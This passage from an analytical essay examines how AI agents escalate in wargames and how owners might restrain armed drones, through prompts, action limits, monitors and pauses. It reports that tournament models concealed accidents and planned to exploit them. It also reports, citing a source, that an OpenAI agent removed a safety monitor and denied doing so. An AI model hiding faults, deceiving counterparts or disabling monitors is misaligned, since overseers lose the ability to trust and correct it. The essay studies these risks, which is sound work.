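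Gemini twice relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior to predict its next move just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike. In one game, GPT-5.2's threats had gone further than its actions for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted that the latest warning was a bluff. But GPT-5.2 had much less reason to hold back by the last turn.

A patrol drone has a deadline whenever its fuel runs low. If agent A has seen drone B turn back on 20 patrols when B had plenty of fuel, A has learned little about what B will do two minutes before B has to go home. B's owner can find out by running the same simulated encounter with different amounts of time remaining.

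### Accidents that looked deliberate

The tournament had 46 accidental escalations, in 18 of the 21 games. After each accident, the game privately notified the model that had escalated and prompted it to consider signalling the mistake to the other side, but no model ever did. Some planned to use the mistake instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more prone to risk than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

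The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. When Claude had an accident, for example, GPT-5.2 attributed the escalation to "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the common human error of explaining what others do by their character instead of their circumstances.

Recognising the accidents would have been difficult in any case. Suppose that 10% of an agent's nuclear-level actions exceed its signal by accident. If it also deliberately exceeds its signal in 70% of the remaining cases, an action that exceeds the signal has only about a 14% chance of being accidental. If it does so deliberately in only 5% of them, the chance is 69%. Claude's habit of exceeding its signals therefore made its real accidents much harder to believe than those of an agent that usually does what it says.

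Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because the other side could not check the claim and accidents tended to win territory for the side that had them. The models' silence about accidents is therefore weak evidence that they would hide a fault from an opponent when both sides would gain from the truth. In the Diplomacy experiments, however, apologies worked quite well.

A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how accidents worked in Payne's simulation. Accidents could only make an action more forceful, and the first nuclear step on the escalation ladder was only nine steps below full nuclear war. In both accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, in one case three steps below the top, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. This ended the game immediately, so neither side had a chance to explain or forgive. The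 post objects to Payne's description of GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the ladder, in contrast to Claude.

The objection is sound. Both models always chose to stop short of full nuclear war, but an agent that stops two steps from it in a world with accidents is not being especially careful. Suppose that 10% of actions have accidents, and that an accident is equally likely to add one, two or three steps. A threat against cities, two steps below full nuclear war, then leads to it about 7% of the time. Claude reached that level ten times, which would carry about a 50% chance of at least one such war.

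These accidents also don't show whether forgiveness can restore peace after a mistake, as it does in generous tit for tat. Restoring peace requires a period of cooperation to return to, and Payne's scoring never rewarded one.

### Single answers and whole crises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reported less alarming results from a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by varying details such as which country was making the decision. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

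The models chose a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of these answers. Nearly all of those choices were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. A language model could still influence such a decision by drafting the options that officials choose from.

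The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on just 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs.

| Model | All five answers the same | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
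| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Consistency doesn't imply restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

This instability weakens the conclusions from Payne's tournament. If GPT-5.2 switches between nuclear and non-nuclear answers on a fifth of identical prompts, a single game may show only one of several ways the crisis could have gone, because a different choice on one turn changes what both sides see on the next.

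The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons partly because they count different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one. The forum post similarly reports that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. Readers who see the 95% figure in headlines could easily think the models launched nuclear strikes on nearly every turn.

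Counting per game rather than per choice explains only part of the gap. Even if a model chose a nuclear strike 2% of the time, more often than any model in the benchmark did, only about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from events during a game, such as retaliation, a worsening position or an approaching deadline, and from the scoring.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their results can be roughly compared. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of the benchmark's scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, which is close to Payne's text about a threatened government. The added sentences increased how often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options by about 4 percentage points, whereas it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games. Alarming language alone therefore probably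 doesn't explain the deadline effect.

Changing the country had a larger effect than those sentences did. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, but an owner still can't assume that an agent tested while representing one country will behave the same way when representing another.

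The benchmark collects single recommendations with no opponent involved, so it can show how a model tends to answer and how stable the answer is, but not whether anyone would exploit the model's restraint, whether the model would keep its word or how it would respond to an accident. Repeated play can show all of these, but each game follows only one path, so it takes many games to separate a model's habits from luck. The benchmark is closer to a situation where an official consults a model once, and the tournament is closer to one where an agent has control for the whole crisis.

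The benchmark's fixed options also leave out much of what restraint involves in practice, such as signalling privately, negotiating or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to escalation scenarios. In the arms control scenarios, which normally offered only cooperation or refusal, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

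An owner testing a drone's software would need to run whole encounters and repeat each one many times. An agent that fires without good reason in 5% of encounters still has about a 36% chance of passing 20 tests. It takes about 60 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%, and the owner would have to start again after changing the prompt.

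## Instructions, action limits and pauses that hold an agent back

If a drone's software fails its tests, its owner can rewrite the instructions, switch to a model whose developer trained it to show more restraint, block certain actions in separate code, or make the drone wait before it acts. Rewriting the instructions is the easiest option, but a model that disregards them can still fire the drone's gun unless other software has locked it.

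### A sentence about de-escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' game of eight invented nations with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They used only the scenario that begins without conflict and ran ten games per condition. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60 for nuclear escalation.

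| Change to the game | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective instruction told the model to write up to 250 words of private thoughts about de-escalation before choosing its actions. It added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The research summary was about as long as this instruction but had much less effect, perhaps because the model only had to read it.

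Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it makes the most likely answer even more likely, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. Suppose a model must output either "hold" or "attack", and the probability of "attack" is 10% at temperature 1. At 0.5, that probability falls to about 1%. But if it started at 60%, it would rise to 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. In the benchmark of nuclear decisions, the most consistent model also recommended nuclear use most often.

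Neither method stopped the nations from escalating. On the last of the 14 days, the mean score was 11.1 without any change, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. Nuclear actions fell to zero with that prompt, but there were only about six across the ten unmodified games. If all six came from two games, the chance of seeing none in ten new games without the prompt would be about 11%.

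Elbaum and Panter tested one small model. They didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that gave away everything it owned would have scored very well. All eight nations also received the same prompt, so none had a more restrained neighbour to exploit. A more useful test for A's owner would be to give the prompt to only one of the eight nations and record what it lost.

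They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also expect better models to respond at least as well, since Mistral-7B should be unusually hard to restrain. That expectation is reasonable for a game with no clear prize. But in League and Dawson's game, the players used nuclear weapons once one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, and a sentence about de-escalation might have little effect on a model given such an order.

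### What developers train models to do with other agents

Training can make a model restrained before its owner writes any prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to act and why, directly covers opposing agents. In one example, Claude negotiates for one person against an agent that represents someone else and might be another copy of Claude.

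Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and may treat them with suspicion once it becomes clear that they are adversarial. This is a mild form of conditional cooperation. But this guidance doesn't define how clear the evidence has to be or how a suspected agent can regain trust, so a drone's owner would have to supply both rules.

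Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, text from tools or quoted material has no authority by default, even if it contains commands. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the chain of command, which determines whose instructions count, fundamentally unchanged, so a command from B should still carry no weight with A. The revision also lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Both companies therefore try to guard against the hidden instructions that worked well in the MIT negotiation competition.

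The revised Model Spec comes closer to addressing inadvertent escalation than the constitution's passage on other agents does. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and the spec gives more guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. However, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI changed the control of side effects from a rule nobody can override to a default that users can override. B's owner therefore couldn't count on A to control its side effects, even if the owner knew which model A was running.

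Another new rule tells the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. In a wargame, a model that believes nobody can be hurt has less reason to hold back, so its test results would be weak evidence of how it would act in real encounters. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The omission would be serious for an armed drone, because destroying B is the direct effect of shooting at it.

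A jammed drone needs judgment in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes such judgment an explicit aim, alongside faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Sources differ on how far trained character carries over to unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on material that resembled the test also reduced misbehaviour on it, but this improvement didn't show up in separate audits. Jack Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*.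 He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training failed to generalize. They suggest that if A's owner trained a model on thousands of encounters at the median line, it could score excellently there but show little restraint towards an unfamiliar craft elsewhere. Teaching the reasons for restraint may carry over better, but no experiment described here has tested this with an armed opponent. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 seemed to prefer restraint until it faced a deadline.

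### Limits in separate code

An action limit blocks an action whatever the model outputs. For example, A's gun controller might block every command to fire unless B has fired first. Neither a message that tricks the model nor a change in the prompt's layout affects the controller.

In a graduated response, the owner lists the available actions from mildest to most harmful and limits how far down the list A may go in each situation.

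| What B does | The most A may do |
|---|---|
| Approaches the line | Record B and keep its distance |
| Crosses the line | Show lights, rock its wings and follow |
| Locks weapons radar onto A | Release decoys and withdraw |
| Fires at A | Return fire if it can't get away |

How high the limit lets a drone respond matters more than the number of steps. If each drone may go one step higher than the other's last act, two peaceful drones can climb from the bottom of this list to the top in three moves. Limiting the response to the level of B's last act prevents that, as long as both sides agree on which acts are equivalent. B can exploit the list by staying just below the act that would trigger the next response, for example by approaching the line every day without crossing it.

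The related legal idea of proportionality requires some fit between a response and the act that provoked it. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that this requirement limits escalation between programs that respond to attacks on networks. But he warns that reading it too strictly favors whoever attacks first, and he wants victims to have some leeway.

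The right amount of leeway is hard to choose, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose agents A and B may each respond with at most c times the harm they believe they have suffered, and each overestimates that harm by a factor of m. If both always respond at the limit, each response is c × m times as harmful as the one before. When m is 1.5, the sixth response is about 11 times as harmful as the original act if c is 1, but only 18% as harmful if c is 0.5.

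A low limit can also make provocation profitable. In the weekly prisoner's dilemma, a lone crossing raises B's payoff by 2 and lowers A's by 3, so A's response must lower B's payoff by more than 2 to deter B. That means c × m must be above two-thirds, but it must also be below 1 for the exchange to die out. If A's owner knows that m is 1.5, any c between 0.44 and 0.67 meets both conditions. If m could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, no single limit is sure to work, because c must be above 0.67 if the estimates are accurate and below 0.67 if they are 50% too high. Better sensors or a neutral arbitrator would narrow the range of m.

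Margulies would grant leeway only to states that take precautions. These include mapping an adversary's network in advance, helping to repair the damage a response causes, and regularly reviewing how the agents perform. Repair is an unusual idea for military planners, but it suits software well because the side that disabled a system may be able to supply the patch that restores it. Part of this is a proposal for what the law should become.

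He also recommends having a second system monitor the agent. That works only if the agent can't interfere with the monitor. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A drone's monitor should therefore run on hardware that the main software can't change.

### Acts that nobody can undo

The strictest common limit bars irreversible acts without human approval. A can switch off a radar or fly back across a line, but it can't restore a drone it has shot down. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and to do nothing when two of the highest-level rules conflict. These are still instructions to the model. The locks on many nuclear weapons are a firmer precedent, since they prevent the weapons' own crews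 from arming them without a code from higher command.

A jammed drone can't ask for approval, so under this rule it would never fire. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the drone protects. With the first estimate of B's intent, the rule would have made no difference to A's owner, because A held its fire anyway. But once the two owners had agreed never to lock on, being able to shoot cut the expected loss for A's owner by about four-fifths. Giving up that option may be worthwhile to avoid a war over a software fault, but it might well not be if A were guarding a ship with a crew of 100.

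Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Margulies describes automation bias, people's tendency to overrate the accuracy of machines, which can lead them to check a machine's recommendation only briefly. Human control also did not prevent the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane that a person decided to shoot down.

An agent could also get around a limit with help from another agent. Mowshowitz notes that under the revised Model Spec, GPT must not circumvent prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. A rule against firing achieves very little if A's software may still pass B's position to a nearby armed drone that has no such limit, so the limit has to cover the whole fleet.

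### Five seconds on the futures market

Pausing every agent at once interrupts a spiral even if nobody understands what caused it. The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

An investor had started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the future level of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. High-speed trading programs bought many of them and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each program was reacting to prices that the others' sales were pushing down.

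At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. During the halt, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

The halt may not fully explain the recovery, because the contract had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes and bargain hunters might have bought it anyway. The halt also applied to only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier.

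The halt also depended on an exchange that both buyers and sellers had to obey. Nobody could gain by trading first during the halt. The disputed line has no authority that both A and B must obey, so a pause by A doesn't stop B.

### When waiting is too dangerous

Suppose A has concluded that B is probably hostile and is about to fire. It could wait a few seconds and look again. If B is hostile, let r be the chance that it destroys A during the wait. If B is harmless, let s be the chance that the second look shows it. If wrongly attacking is k times as bad as wrongly holding fire, and q is the probability that B is hostile, then waiting is better than firing at once when

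r < s × k(1 − q)/q

This assumes that A never mistakes a hostile drone for a harmless one on the second look, and that A can still stop B after the wait. With q at 98% and k at 10, A should wait if r is below about 20%, provided it always recognises a harmless drone on the second look. If it recognises a harmless drone only half the time, the limit falls to 10%. If both mistakes are equally bad, A should wait only if r is below 2%, even if its second look is always right.

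So a pause is riskiest where striking first gives the biggest advantage, which is also where a false alarm is most likely to start a fight. An owner can reduce the risk by having A move away while it waits. At 40 metres a second, A covers 200 metres in a five-second pause, which might take it out of range of a light gun. Staying in place for a fixed five seconds would be a mistake, because an opponent that discovered the rule could plan an attack that takes only four seconds.

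On a computer network, an agent can disconnect one of its owner's machines immediately, since the owner can reconnect it later, but wait for a person before touching a machine that belongs to somebody else. Margulies argues that machines have to respond because a few seconds can determine how much damage an intrusion does. That is a strong argument for fast defence but a weaker one for fast retaliation.

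A wargame published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggests that owners may remove pauses just when they need them. In the game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), players managed a crisis in East Asia in which both sides used autonomous systems widely. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, to signal resolve. Giving the machines more freedom may impress an opponent, but it takes away the time in which a person could notice a mistake.

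This was a single exploratory game, and the machines' behaviour in it reflects what the players and organisers expect of machines. Real software might be slower or quicker to fire. The result is consistent with CNAS's concern about fights that escalate before people can intervene.

### A procedure for the disputed line

A's owner could combine these methods in a procedure and load it before launch. The numbers come from the earlier examples, so a real owner would have to replace them.

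1. Record B's position, course and radar signals, and calculate how far off A's own position might be. If A may have crossed the line itself, turn back before judging B.
2. Estimate the probability that B is hostile, allowing for the possibility that it is only probing.
3. Show the agreed signal, leave the weapons radar off and turn towards A's own side.
4. Keep moving away for five seconds and look again. Skip the wait only if B has fired.
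5. If B keeps coming, choose the mildest action that would prevent the harm, and go no higher than the level of B's last act.
6. Fire only if B has fired, the probability that it is hostile is above 91%, and A can't get away. An owner who wants a person to approve every shot should delete this step.
7. Once B withdraws or stops, go home and give the recording to the owner, who can complain to B's owner or apologise.
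8. If B crossed without an explanation, cross once on the next patrol in reply, but let about one such crossing in ten go unanswered.
9. Then turn back at the line again unless B crosses once more, and lower the estimate of B's hostility as peaceful patrols accumulate.

Steps 8 and 9 are the most tested, through decades of simulated prisoner's dilemmas, including many with errors. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent with measured punishment is the closest to a working version, but it played small games in which it could see everything. Masters and Sardina tested a form of step 2 on simulated grids, without an armed opponent trying to look harmless.

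Human crews have used steps 3 and 7 at sea since the 1970s, with fairly good results, but both are still proposals for machines. The evidence for step 4 comes mainly from a trading halt that applied to everyone at once, which A's pause would not. The limits in steps 5 and 6 are based on legal argument and arithmetic, although the officers who planned responses to the loss of a drone also chose mild measures first. The check on A's own position in step 1 is based on the simulations of contrite players.

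The procedure as a whole appears to be untested. A's owner could start testing it in simulation by training an attacker against it, focusing on the five-second wait and the rule that A can't shoot first, because a hostile B has the most to gain from them.
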